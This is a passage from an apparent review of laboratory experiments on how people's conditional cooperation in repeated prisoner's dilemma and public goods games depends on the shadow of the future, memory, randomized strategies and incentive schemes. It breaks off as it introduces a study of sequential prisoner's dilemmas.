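An earlier version of the Tilburg paper, *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2009), includes two further treatments at Northwestern University, with non-economics students and δ = 0.5. They differed only in whether each player earned 20 or 23 points from mutual cooperation.

| Second mover's strategy | 20 points | 23 points |
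| --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 60% | 28% |
| Reputation building | 27% | 31% |
| Strong reciprocity | 10% | 23% |
| Always cooperate or other | 2% | 18% |

The higher payoff halved the share of unconditional defection and more than doubled strong reciprocity, but it hardly changed reputation building. If people had calculated selfishly, reputation building would have changed a great deal. By the formula that gives 2.8% for Tilburg, it is profitable at 20 points only if at least 44% of first movers are strong reciprocators, compared with 11% at 23 points. If first movers resembled second movers, reputation building was profitable at 23 points and lost money at 20. People who cooperated for the sake of the future apparently didn't work out whether doing so was profitable.

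Strong reciprocity may have increased because second movers gave up less and their partners gained more. By returning cooperation in the last round, a second mover gave up 13 points and gave the partner 14 in the first treatment, compared with 10 and 17 in the second. But as Reuben and Suetens point out, players are also more likely to make a mistake when it loses them fewer points. The samples were also small, with 34 and 32 second movers, so the difference in strong reciprocity is only about four people.

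### Uncertain and known endings

Cooperation might rise with δ simply because matches last longer. To check this, Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared random endings with fixed ones of the same average length. His 390 students at UCLA never met the same partner in two matches. In half of the sessions, a die decided after each round whether the match went on, with δ of 0.5 or 0.75, so that matches lasted two or four rounds on average. In the other half, they lasted exactly two or four rounds. Everyone also played one-round games. The table shows cooperation from the fourth match onwards:

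| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round only | 9–10% | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Players cooperated more in every round when the end of the match was uncertain than when it was known. They weren't overestimating how long matches of random length would last, since in a separate experiment 93% of people guessed the correct average or less. In the known last round, cooperation fell to about its level in one-round games, so having a history with the partner did not raise it when no future rounds remained.

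These averages do not rule out a reaction to the partner's last move. In the four-round matches, 19% of players cooperated in the third round and 11% in the fourth. The fourth-round cooperation could have come entirely from players whose partner had just cooperated, in which case more than half of those players cooperated in return. It could also have been equally common whatever the partner had just done, which would mean there was no reaction.

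A known end also reduced early cooperation less than theory predicts. Compared with one-round games, games with an uncertain end and an expected length of four rounds raised first-round cooperation by 37 percentage points, and games with exactly four rounds raised it by 24. For two rounds, the increases were 22 and 3 points. Players apparently act as if cooperation has a future as long as the last round is a few rounds away.

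Experience with other partners also mattered. When δ was 0.5, players cooperated 15% of the time if they had just played one-round games and 38% if they had just played games with δ = 0.75. The shared future was the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects what players had learned to expect from people in general.

### Whether players need to hide that they are selfish

Kreps and colleagues proposed the standard explanation for cooperation before a known end, in which a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat and the partner can't be sure it is an imitation. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested this explanation by removing the doubt. They had 264 people at Ohio State University play ten-round matches in which one player moved first. After five matches, the players learned that they would play five more with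 new partners. In one treatment, both players could see each other's full record from the first five matches. In the other, only the first mover's record was visible.

A first mover who sees that a second mover defected on cooperating partners in earlier matches can tell that this is not a tit-for-tat player and, according to the theory, should defect from the start. The theory therefore predicts less cooperation when records are visible. Instead, first movers cooperated 61% of the time when they could see the second mover's record and 53% when they couldn't. Second movers were willing to return cooperation 73% of the time when their records were visible and 68% when they were hidden. Both increases are only weakly significant.

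Individual choices also contradict the theory. In the treatment with visible records, 38 second movers usually either defected from the start or cooperated for a while and then stopped. In the later matches, only ten of them mostly defected from the start.

First movers did use the records. The table shows how many rounds passed on average before they defected, when their partner was someone who had usually defected from the start:

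| First mover's own habit in the first five matches | Partner's record hidden | Partner's record visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually opened with cooperation | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Usually opened with defection | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Seeing the record made trusting players more cautious and distrustful players more cooperative, until the two groups behaved almost alike. We would expect this if players were using the record to predict how long their partner would cooperate.

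Cox and colleagues propose a simpler theory in which each player guesses when the partner will stop playing tit-for-tat and plans to stop first. A first mover who thinks the partner is equally likely to stop at any point should play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. A second mover with the same belief should stop after eight. The reaction still depends on the future, because cooperating now keeps the partner cooperating, but nobody has to pretend to be unselfish. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed their plans by chat. The teams tried to defect one round before their opponents and showed no sign of imitating an irrational player.

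### Learning when to stop

If players plan to stop cooperating just before their partners do, experience should make them stop earlier and earlier. Past experiments seemed to give conflicting evidence on whether this happens. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyzes five of them and adds a new one in which each person played 20 or 30 matches. Matches lasted four or eight rounds, and the payoffs made cooperation either easy (g = 1, l = 1.42) or difficult (g = 3, l = 2.83).

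They found that people learn two things, which have opposite effects on cooperation. At first, many players switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, they adopt threshold strategies, cooperating until either someone defects or a planned round arrives, and defecting from then on. Early lapses become rarer, so cooperation in the first rounds can rise. Players also learn to plan their defection for an earlier round, because the best response to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. Excluding matches that broke down at once, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier every ten matches.

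| | Chance of a Grim partner needed to make Grim worthwhile | First round, matches 1–15 | First round, matches 16–30 | Last round, matches 1–15 | Last round, matches 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

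First-round cooperation depended heavily on the value of the remaining rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that made cooperation equally risky in the games in the two middle rows, although one game was twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. If people cooperated in long games only because they found it hard to reason back from the end, the longer game should have produced more cooperation.

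By the second half of the session, last-round cooperation was 3 or 4% in every game. A player with a threshold strategy reacts to the partner as Grim does until a planned round, then stops reacting. A reaction function estimated from all rounds of such a match averages over both phases, so the estimated reaction weakens as players move the planned round earlier, even if their reactions before that round stay the same.

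The process can be very slow. In simulations based on estimates of how each person learned, first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game stayed above 80% long after a laboratory session would have ended. The process may also stop. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. First defections came earlier for several days, then settled after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating as long as their partner did.

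If such players keep cooperating through the last round, at least 16% of last-round choices should be cooperative, because random pairing puts two of them together 16% of the time. In the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues, only 3% of last-round choices were cooperative, so at most about 17% of those players could have been this persistent. Laboratory groups evidently differ a good deal in how many people will cooperate without a future.

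### How much of the reaction is left

Only Reuben and Suetens measured the reaction with the future removed and the partner's choice known. At Tilburg, the future accounted for at least three fifths of second movers' reaction and possibly all of it. At Northwestern, where mutual cooperation was worth 23 points, reputation building produced 48% of second movers' conditional cooperation, and strong reciprocity, which does not depend on the future, produced 44%. The experiments by Dal Bó and by Embrey and colleagues support a large role for the future but can't measure its size, because players' expectations changed along with their incentives. Cox and colleagues' results concern how the future matters but don't show how much of the reaction it accounts for.

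In public goods games, much more of the reaction can remain without a shared future. In Fischbacher and Gächter's average contribution table, which applied to a single round, contributions rose by about 0.4 tokens for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution. Giving also helped others more in that game, because they gained twice what the giver lost, whereas a second mover at Tilburg gave up 11 points to give the partner 12. The benefit to others can't be the whole reason, though, because it was just as large in Horita and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where players in reshuffled groups didn't react to their new groupmates' records. Being able to choose how much to give may matter too, since a player who wants to return 40% of what others give can do so with tokens but has to choose all or nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

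## Whether players copy the partner, respond to the joint outcome, or look further back

The main candidate rules, tit-for-tat, Grim and semi-grim, all lead to cooperation after both players cooperate (cc) and defection after both defect (dd), though semi-grim allows a few exceptions. They differ after a round in which only one player cooperated. Under tit-for-tat the two players swap choices, under Grim both defect, and under semi-grim both have the same intermediate chance of cooperating.

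The rules also use different amounts of history. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move, semi-grim depends on both players' last moves, and Grim strictly depends on the whole match. In practice, a Grim player can usually rely on the last round alone, because play can return to cc after a defection only if the Grim player cooperates by mistake. If that happens, a true Grim player defects in the next round, while a player who looks only at the last round cooperates.

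### Cooperation after each outcome

Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, noticed the semi-grim pattern in four experiments with 748 players. On average, the players cooperated about 90% of the time after cc, 30% after either cd or dc, and 10% after dd. Backhaus and Breitmoser later checked the pattern in their larger collection of 12 experiments. The last two rows below divide players by whether they opened matches with cooperation more often than the median player.

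| | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of sessions | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Second half of sessions | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Second half, usually open with cooperation | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Second half, usually open with defection | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Breitmoser calls this cooperation without reciprocity, because the victims of a defection are as willing to cooperate in the next round as the players who defected on them. Semi-grim players still respond strongly to their partner. The partner's cooperation raises their own chance of cooperating from 0.3 to 0.9 if they cooperated too, and from 0.1 to 0.3 if they didn't, which makes semi-grim a form of moody conditional cooperation. But they respond only to how many of the two players cooperated, not to which one did, so the own-lag and other-lag coefficients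 in a linear reaction function would be equal.

The claim fits players overall better than it fits those who usually opened with cooperation. Those players cooperated 21 percentage points more often after dc than after cd, which is the direction tit-for-tat predicts. The overall averages hide this because the mix of players differs between the two outcomes. The figures in the table imply that habitual defectors made nearly two thirds of the choices after dc, but less than a third of those after cd.

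### When semi-grim play is an equilibrium

Selfish players will randomize only if cooperating and defecting give them the same expected payoff. Let p, q and r be the partner's chances of cooperating after cc, after either mixed outcome, and after dd. Let V be how much more a player can expect to earn from this round on if the partner is certain to cooperate now rather than certain to defect.

If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting gains the player g but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from p to q. If the partner is about to defect, cooperating loses the player l but raises that chance from r to q. The player is indifferent in both cases if

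δV(p − q) = g and δV(q − r) = l.

To find V, consider a player who defects in this round. If the partner cooperates, the player earns 1 + g now instead of 0, and the partner's next chance of cooperating is q instead of r, which is worth l. So V = 1 + g + l. Adding the two conditions then gives

p − r = (g + l) / [δ(1 + g + l)].

Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, δ must be at least (g + l)/(1 + g + l), which is also the threshold at which cooperation becomes the safer choice. Breitmoser proves that this kind of equilibrium exists only above the threshold, and suggests that this is why players start to cooperate there.

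The exact probabilities fit less well. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the formula requires gaps of 0.35 between p and q and 0.46 between q and r (for example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.14). Players cooperated 96% of the time after cc and 10% after dd, but 33% and 56% after the two mixed outcomes. Backhaus and Breitmoser also found semi-grim averages in games where no such equilibrium exists, so equilibrium can't be the whole explanation.

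### Telling unpredictable people from a mixed crowd

Average cooperation rates can look semi-grim even if nobody randomizes. Suppose everyone uses tit-for-tat, Grim or Always Defect, and chooses the wrong action by mistake 5% of the time. If 30% of the players who reach dc use tit-for-tat, cooperation after dc is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%, or 32%. Cooperation is 95% among the tit-for-tat and Grim players who reach cc, and 5% after dd. These averages match three of the four cooperation rates in the semi-grim pattern, although no player uses a semi-grim strategy.

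All three strategies defect after cd, when the player cooperated and the partner defected, so together they produce only 5% cooperation there. The actual rate is about a third. Backhaus and Breitmoser use this gap to argue against the common view that these three strategies account for most play. To match the actual rate, about 30% of the players who reach cd would have to cooperate there as a rule, either because they always cooperate or because they overlook a first defection. With these players added, the average cooperation rates after cc, cd, dc and dd are 95%, 32%, 32% and 5%, which cannot be distinguished from the averages of a population of semi-grim players.

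Watching the same person repeatedly distinguishes a mixed crowd from semi-grim players. If we see each person ten times after cd, 91% of the mixed crowd will make the same choice at least nine times, compared with 12% if everyone cooperates with probability 0.32, as semi-grim players do. Even two observations per person help, since the two choices will match about 90% of the time in the mixed crowd and 56% of the time among semi-grim players.

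Backhaus and Breitmoser made a similar check on everyone with at least five choices after a given outcome. They tested whether each person's choices differed significantly from tosses of a fair coin:

| Players who differed from a coin | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of sessions | 85% | 24% | 43% | 84% |
| Second half of sessions | 92% | 31% | 55% | 90% |

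The figures for cd are the most informative. The test is weak, because someone with five to eight choices passes only by choosing the same way every time. But a player who followed any of the three strategies and slipped 5% of the time would have at least a 66% chance of passing, and one who slipped 10% of the time at least a 43% chance. Switching between the three strategies from match to match can't explain the low figures either, since all of them defect after cd. However, the sample probably contains too many forgiving people, because without slipping, a Grim player can reach cd only once in a match and an Always Defect player can't reach it at all.

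Their formal comparison of models gave fixed strategies a large head start. For each treatment, they tried 27 models, made up of nine lists of strategies and three assumptions about how players change strategy between matches. They then chose the best model for each of the 32 treatments separately, which amounts to choosing among 27³², or about 10⁴⁶, combinations, and they applied no penalty for the search. A model with three types of player still fitted significantly better:

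- Defectors defect in nearly every round.
- Cautious cooperators open with cooperation 20% to 50% of the time, then play semi-grim.
- Strong cooperators open with cooperation more than 90% of the time in most treatments, then play semi-grim in the same way.

Even a version with the probabilities set in advance at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 beat the fixed strategies in the first halves of sessions and did about as well as they did in the second halves.

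This is good evidence that fixed strategies with occasional slips leave out something important, but weaker evidence that people deliberately randomize. The fixed-strategy models assume that slips are equally common after every outcome, so someone who generally plays tit-for-tat but hesitates after a partner's defection would look more like a semi-grim player. Backhaus and Breitmoser accept that players may experience every choice as deliberate, and regard randomization as the best description available to an observer who can't predict those choices.

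The share of semi-grim players also depends on how many slips the researcher allows. When Backhaus and Breitmoser assigned each person to a single best-fitting strategy, they classified 61% of people as semi-grim if they allowed 1% slips and 52% if they allowed 3%. Allowing 5%, as they did in their simulations, would probably lower the share further.

### What people choose when they can randomize

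Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55% of players used tit-for-tat in one treatment of a Dal Bó and Fréchette experiment, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% of players in the same treatment were semi-grim. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to avoid such disputes by asking people for their probabilities of cooperating.

At Purdue University, 124 people used sliders to set their chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes. R was 32 and δ was 0.95. After some practice, they committed to their strategies for 20 matches and could then revise them for another 20.

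In the final 20 matches, 67% of the strategies randomized in at least one situation. Another 30% were exactly tit-for-tat, Grim or Always Defect, although the sliders allowed more than ten billion combinations. Nobody submitted an exact semi-grim strategy, and only ten people came within 25 percentage points of one without also coming that close to Grim.

The most common kind of randomizing strategy resembled tit-for-tat. A typical one cooperated 95% of the time after cc, 25% after cd, 60% after dc and 10% after dd. Habitual cooperators behaved similarly in Backhaus and Breitmoser's data, so the two studies disagree less about cooperative players than their conclusions suggest.

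People randomized less with experience. Between the two sets of 20 matches, 48 people made their strategies less random and 24 made them more random. The less random strategies also earned more. Romero and Rosokha projected these changes forward and found that about 90% of strategies would end up close to tit-for-tat, Grim or Always Defect. The projection assumes people would keep revising their strategies in the same way, which a single session can't establish.

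Since they knew what everyone had submitted, Romero and Rosokha could also test the usual estimation methods. When they fitted Breitmoser's list of strategies to the resulting choices, the estimated share of semi-grim players was 35%, although nobody had submitted that strategy. Semi-grim fits most players well after cc and dd, which made up about 80% of rounds, and its one adjustable probability covers the rest. A list of 20 fixed strategies made the opposite mistake. It put tit-for-tat at 41%, apparently by absorbing many of the blurred versions. (Breitmoser's list ignored the first round, an omission that Backhaus and Breitmoser later corrected.)

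The sliders may have encouraged randomizing, because 99 of their 101 settings were random. In two later treatments, people first decided whether a rule should randomize at all, and their rules could look back up to eight rounds. More than half still randomized somewhere (53% with δ = 0.95 and 55% with δ = 0.75), but the randomness in their strategies' choices fell by about half. Some of the original randomizing may have substituted for longer memory. One participant's strategy always defected unless the partner had cooperated anyway in both of the previous two rounds. It contained no randomness, but judged by the previous round alone, it seemed to cooperate 31% of the time after dc.

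Heller and Tubul interpret ordinary round-by-round play as close to fixed strategies. They match their five clusters to Always Defect, tit-for-tat that defects first, Grim, tit-for-tat and Always Cooperate. They find moderate but systematic departures from each strategy that matter for describing behavior. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that all the clusters except Always Defect are closer to semi-grim than to any fixed strategy.

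Backhaus and Breitmoser's own data show why both descriptions are possible. When they assigned each player to the best-fitting fixed strategy, the groups behaved as follows:

| Best-fitting fixed strategy | Share of players | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Defect | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grim | 22% | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
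| Tit-for-tat | 21% | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defecting first | 13% | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Always cooperate | 7% | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The groups differ widely after dc, so using a single semi-grim probability for everyone probably hides variation between people. But sorting people by their choices exaggerates the differences, because someone who happened to cooperate often after dc is more likely to be put in a tit-for-tat group. After cd, the first four groups cooperated about 20% of the time, although the strategies attributed to them never cooperate there. Most people therefore seem to follow familiar strategies only loosely, and they are least predictable after they cooperate and their partner defects.

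### Whether players wait for a second defection

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied matches in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, so a defection could be an accident. If the computer reverses one choice in ten, two players who both try to cooperate have a 57% chance of at least one accidental defection within four rounds. After such an accident, mutual cooperation would break down under both Grim and tit-for-tat. The participants became more lenient, often waiting for a second defection before they punished, and more forgiving, returning to cooperation after punishing. A player who waits for a second defection has to remember at least two rounds.

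Breitmoser argues that semi-grim players could produce the same sequences by chance. Suppose a partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating. A semi-grim player cooperates in the next round with probability 0.3 and looks lenient. The player defects once and then cooperates, like a tit-for-tat player, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The player defects at least twice, like someone who uses Grim or punishes each defection for two rounds, with probability 0.49.

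The two accounts predict different reactions to a second defection. A lenient player cooperates after the first and defects after the second, while a semi-grim player has the same chance of cooperating after both. Backhaus and Breitmoser report the rates needed to compare them, here for the second halves of sessions:

| Partner's choice two rounds ago | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
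| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated, or no such round | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Defected | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

After cd, the partner's earlier choice made no difference, so there is no sign that players waited for a second defection before responding. After dc, it made a large difference. If the partner had defected two rounds ago, the player's defection last round was often a punishment, and the partner had since cooperated. If the partner had cooperated two rounds ago, or the match had only just begun, the player had usually defected without provocation. The difference could mean that players remember who defected first, or simply that punishers and habitual defectors are different people.

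Backhaus and Breitmoser's model comparisons support the second explanation. In their model combining Always Defect with semi-grim, letting the semi-grim probabilities depend on the last two rounds didn't improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Fixed strategies with two rounds of memory also fitted worse than those with one. That comparison was less even, because only the one-round strategies could randomize in the first round.

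These findings are compatible with those of Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. In the experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser collected, the computer always carried out players' choices, so a defection couldn't be an accident. Matches also lasted only about four rounds on average (the average δ was about 0.74), so players had little history to remember.

### Longer memory in longer matches

Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, studied matches that lasted 20 rounds on average (δ = 0.95, with R = 32 again). After some ordinary play, 82 people built strategies from rules of the form "if these rounds have just occurred, do this". About three quarters of the choices came from rules based on at most the previous round, but 65 people used a rule based on the last three or more rounds at least once.

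Nearly half of the participants (40) at some point had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat, Grim and semi-grim have no such rule. Romero and Rosokha suggest that players may use it to find out whether they can exploit their partner, which is more worthwhile when many rounds are likely to remain.

These rules help explain why cooperation fell during long matches. It fell even when people made every choice themselves, from 71% in the first four rounds to 63% in the last four in one set of ten matches. To find the cause, Romero and Rosokha ran all the submitted strategies against each other, first complete and then without the rules that looked back more than one round:

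| Simulated cooperation | First four rounds | Last four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rules | 69% | 54% |
| Only rules that look back at most one round | 69% | 66% |

The longer rules therefore accounted for most of the decline. In another simulation, Romero and Rosokha gave players standard strategies and added a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. When everyone had the rule, cooperation fell from 51% to 35%, but the estimated shares of the strategies barely changed. The standard estimation method counted the extra defections as mistakes. A model based only on the previous round can therefore predict most choices correctly without explaining why cooperation breaks down.

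### What longer memory can add

In theory, players who remember more rounds can be more lenient without inviting exploitation. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, so each player earns 1 per round when both always cooperate. To avoid exploitation, a player who remembers only the last round can cooperate at most 50% of the time after the partner defects. At that rate, a constant defector earns 2 × 0.5 = 1 per round, which is no more than full cooperation would give them.

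Someone who remembers two rounds can respond more mildly to a single defection. A partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting pays 0.5 per round on average. If the person cooperates with average probability p in response, the partner earns 2p − 0.5 per round, which is at most 1 when p is at most 0.75. Each defection stays in memory for two rounds, so reducing cooperation by 25 percentage points in both deters the partner as much as reducing it by 50 points in one. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that no other way of deviating requires a stricter response to the mixed records.

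They also simulated populations in which players tended to imitate strategies that earned more, and new strategies occasionally appeared. Longer memory raised average cooperation when strategies could respond to the order of the partner's moves, but not when they could only count how often the partner had cooperated. The simulations concern which strategies spread over time, so they don't show how people in experiments use their memory.

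Backhaus and Breitmoser's figures suggest that players respond to when a partner defected, not just how many times. Players who had just cooperated, and whose partner had defected exactly once in the last two rounds, cooperated again 33% of the time if the defection was in the last round and 92% of the time if it was in the round before. Some of this gap arises because players in the second group had cooperated right after a defection, so they were already more forgiving than most.

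## Which incentives change the reaction and which change only the level of cooperation

When people cooperate more under one set of incentives than under another, they may be reacting more strongly to each other, or they may react the same way but start by cooperating more often. For example, two players who both follow the tit-for-tat reaction function will cooperate for the whole match if both cooperate in the first round, but will never cooperate if both defect in the first round.

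### Three effects of an incentive

An incentive can raise the level of cooperation without changing how anyone responds to others. With a straight-line reaction function, a more generous start has only a temporary effect. If a + b is 0.75, players who start by contributing 4 tokens more are contributing only about 1 token more five rounds later. A higher constant k has a lasting effect because it raises the level at which contributions settle.

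An incentive can also change the mix of types. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, 55% of people were conditional cooperators, and in the average contribution table, giving rose by 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave. If the conditional cooperators accounted for the whole slope, their slopes averaged about 0.77. An incentive that raised their share to 70% would then raise the average slope to 0.54. A researcher who fitted one line to everybody would report a stronger reaction, even if no conditional cooperator responded more strongly than before.

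Finally, an incentive can change how the same person responds to the same history. To detect this, researchers have to observe the same people under different incentives or estimate the reaction of each type of player separately.

### Sharing data for a joint bonus or a prize

Berg and colleagues modelled their experiment on intelligence agencies that hold different parts of the same information. Each database had four entries. Each entry recorded a combination of nationality and language, and whether people with that combination were targets. A player succeeded only by getting all four right. With small endowments, each player held two entries and the partner held the other two. With large endowments, each player received four random draws from the database, which usually included repeats and overlapped with the partner's.

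Under the joint bonus, each player earned $12 if either succeeded. In the tournament, the first to succeed earned $24 and the other got no bonus.

Players filled in entries by hand before sending them, so they could send false ones. Lying was never the most profitable choice, because sending any entry, true or false, cost $1 and sending nothing was free. With small endowments, a player who received two entries, trusted both and still failed could work out that at least one was false.

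| | Small endowments, joint bonus | Small endowments, tournament | Large endowments, joint bonus | Large endowments, tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries shared per player | 1.616 | 1.284 | 1.721 | 1.140 |
| Rounds in which neither player shared | 3.4% | 9.4% | 16% | 35% |
| Other-lag coefficient (b) | 0.258 | 0.231 | 0.382 | 0.206 |
| Change in sharing after the partner sent false data | −0.434 | −0.016 | Not detectable | Not detectable |

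Players shared more under the joint bonus than in the tournaments with both sizes of endowment. They succeeded about half the time in the tournaments and 15 to 20 percentage points more often under the joint bonus. Doubling the endowment of data made no significant difference to sharing under the joint bonus and reduced sharing in the tournament.

The positive values of b are surprising under either incentive. With small endowments and a joint bonus, if the partner sends both entries, the player knows the whole database and both earn $12, so sending anything back wastes money in that round. A selfish player who expected the last round to repeat would therefore share less after the partner had shared more. In the tournament, such a player would share nothing whatever the partner did. The players did neither, but they may have had a strategic reason to reciprocate, because they kept the same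 partner for 16 rounds.

With small endowments, the own-lag coefficients were also close, at 0.523 under the joint bonus and 0.507 in the tournament. If we ignore the other variables in the regression, a + b is 0.781 under the joint bonus and 0.738 in the tournament, so a disturbance to a pair's average takes 2.8 and 2.3 rounds, respectively, to halve.

These sums are almost the same, but a small difference in slopes can produce a large difference in the settled level, which is k / (1 − a − b). If the constant were 0.345 in both treatments, the estimated slopes alone would put sharing at 1.58 and 1.32 entries, a difference of more than three quarters of the observed gap. If a + b were 0.76 in both, constants of 0.39 and 0.31 would produce the whole gap. The estimates aren't precise enough to show which explanation is right, so the incentive may have worked mainly through the slopes, even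 though neither differed significantly between treatments.

### Whether punishment explains the extra sharing

Berg and colleagues conclude that the joint bonus worked mainly by making people punish bad behavior, and that it hardly affected conditional cooperation. Their main evidence is how players responded to false data. With small endowments and a joint bonus, players whose partner had lied shared 0.434 fewer entries in the next round, which cancels the effect of a partner sharing the average amount (0.258 × 1.6 = 0.41). In the tournament, the drop was only 0.016 entries, and the difference between the two drops is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012).

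However, false data were rare, so this estimate depends on relatively few rounds. The response also didn't appear with large endowments. Players in the small-endowment tournament also punished lies, but by sending false data back. Under the joint bonus, players became less likely to lie after their partner had lied, and more likely to lie after their partner had withheld data. The incentive seems to have changed how players punished as much as whether they did.

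It's also unclear how punishing lies would increase sharing. Withholding data to punish a lie itself reduces sharing, so it can raise the average only by deterring something. Players who expect this punishment should lie less, but they have no extra reason to share. The coefficient b, which measures how partners respond to withholding, was nearly the same under both incentives. Players did lie less under the joint bonus, but they also had less reason to lie, because a partner's success earned them $12.

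Conditional cooperation may have changed more than Berg and colleagues suggest. They write that the coefficients on the partner's sharing don't differ significantly across incentive schemes, but with large endowments they report 0.382 under the joint bonus and 0.206 in the tournament (p = 0.044). This is weak evidence that the response changed, since the other of the two comparisons shows almost no difference, but it is even weaker evidence that the response stayed the same.

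The tournaments also changed how players responded to success. Players who had just got the database right shared 0.142 more entries when endowments were small and 0.211 more when they were large. Both effects were significantly larger than under the joint bonus. This fits the idea that people repeat what earned them money, because tournament players had to succeed personally to earn a bonus, while under the joint bonus a partner's success earned them just as much.

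All these comparisons are less certain for two reasons. First, the regressions don't give each pair its own constant, so lasting differences between generous and stingy pairs probably inflate the lag coefficients in every treatment. If the inflation is similar across treatments, the coefficients look more alike than the true reactions are. Second, everyone played with small endowments before large ones, so the rise in b from 0.258 to 0.382 under the joint bonus may reflect practice. Comparisons between incentives are safer because the order of the two incentives varied between participants. Order still had some effect, though, since people who began with the joint bonus later shared less in the large-endowment tournament.

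### Opening choices and later reactions in the prisoner's dilemma

Backhaus and Breitmoser had far more incentives to compare, with 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. For each one, they calculated how much more a player could expect to earn by cooperating than by defecting, in the first round and after each outcome, if others behaved as people in that treatment did on average. They then measured how well this difference predicted cooperation, on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means a perfect prediction:

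| How well expected earnings predict cooperation | First half of sessions | Second half of sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| After cc | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| After cd or dc | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| After dd | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Players' opening choices followed earnings closely, but their later reactions hardly did. Backhaus and Breitmoser found much the same when they estimated a separate strategy for each type of player. The shares of the types depended on how far δ lay above or below (g + l)/(1 + g + l), the threshold at which cooperation becomes the safer choice. As δ rose towards the threshold, defectors became fewer and cooperators more common. As it rose further, strong cooperators began to outnumber cautious ones. On the same scale, distance from the threshold scored 0.66 as a predictor of the share of strong cooperators, but neither this distance nor expected earnings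 scored above 0.14 as a predictor of the cooperators' probabilities of cooperating after the first round.

Even when δ was too low for Grim to sustain cooperation, cooperators kept cooperating after cc, and sometimes after mixed outcomes. Backhaus and Breitmoser suggest that people may at first play a version of the game they know from experience and adapt only gradually to the actual one.

Payoffs and δ don't predict the response probabilities well in these results, but experienced players did react differently in different games. In the second halves of sessions, separate estimates for each treatment fitted the data much better than one set of probabilities for all treatments. In the first halves, the two fitted about equally well. Across the 12 experiments, cooperation after cc ranged only from 92% to 98% in the second halves, but cooperation after cd ranged from 13% to 49%. For players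 who had just cooperated, a partner's cooperation raised the chance of cooperating again by 48 to 79 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from small samples and from differences between laboratories.

The steady cooperation rate after cc may also hide changes in how people react. Suppose a higher temptation turns half of the cooperators into players who always defect. Those players defect from the first round, so they never reach cc. The rate after cc then reflects only the remaining cooperators and stays at 97%, even though half of the original cooperators would now respond to cooperation with defection. Each treatment in the collection had different participants, so Backhaus and Breitmoser could see that the shares of each type differed but could not observe anyone changing type.

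### The same people in eight versions of a game

Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, did follow the same people, recruiting Americans online to play eight one-shot games in which one player moved first and the other responded. Everyone chose for both roles, and as second mover stated how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. Players saw no results until the end. A second mover's stated response therefore doesn't depend on expectations, a shared future or past earnings.

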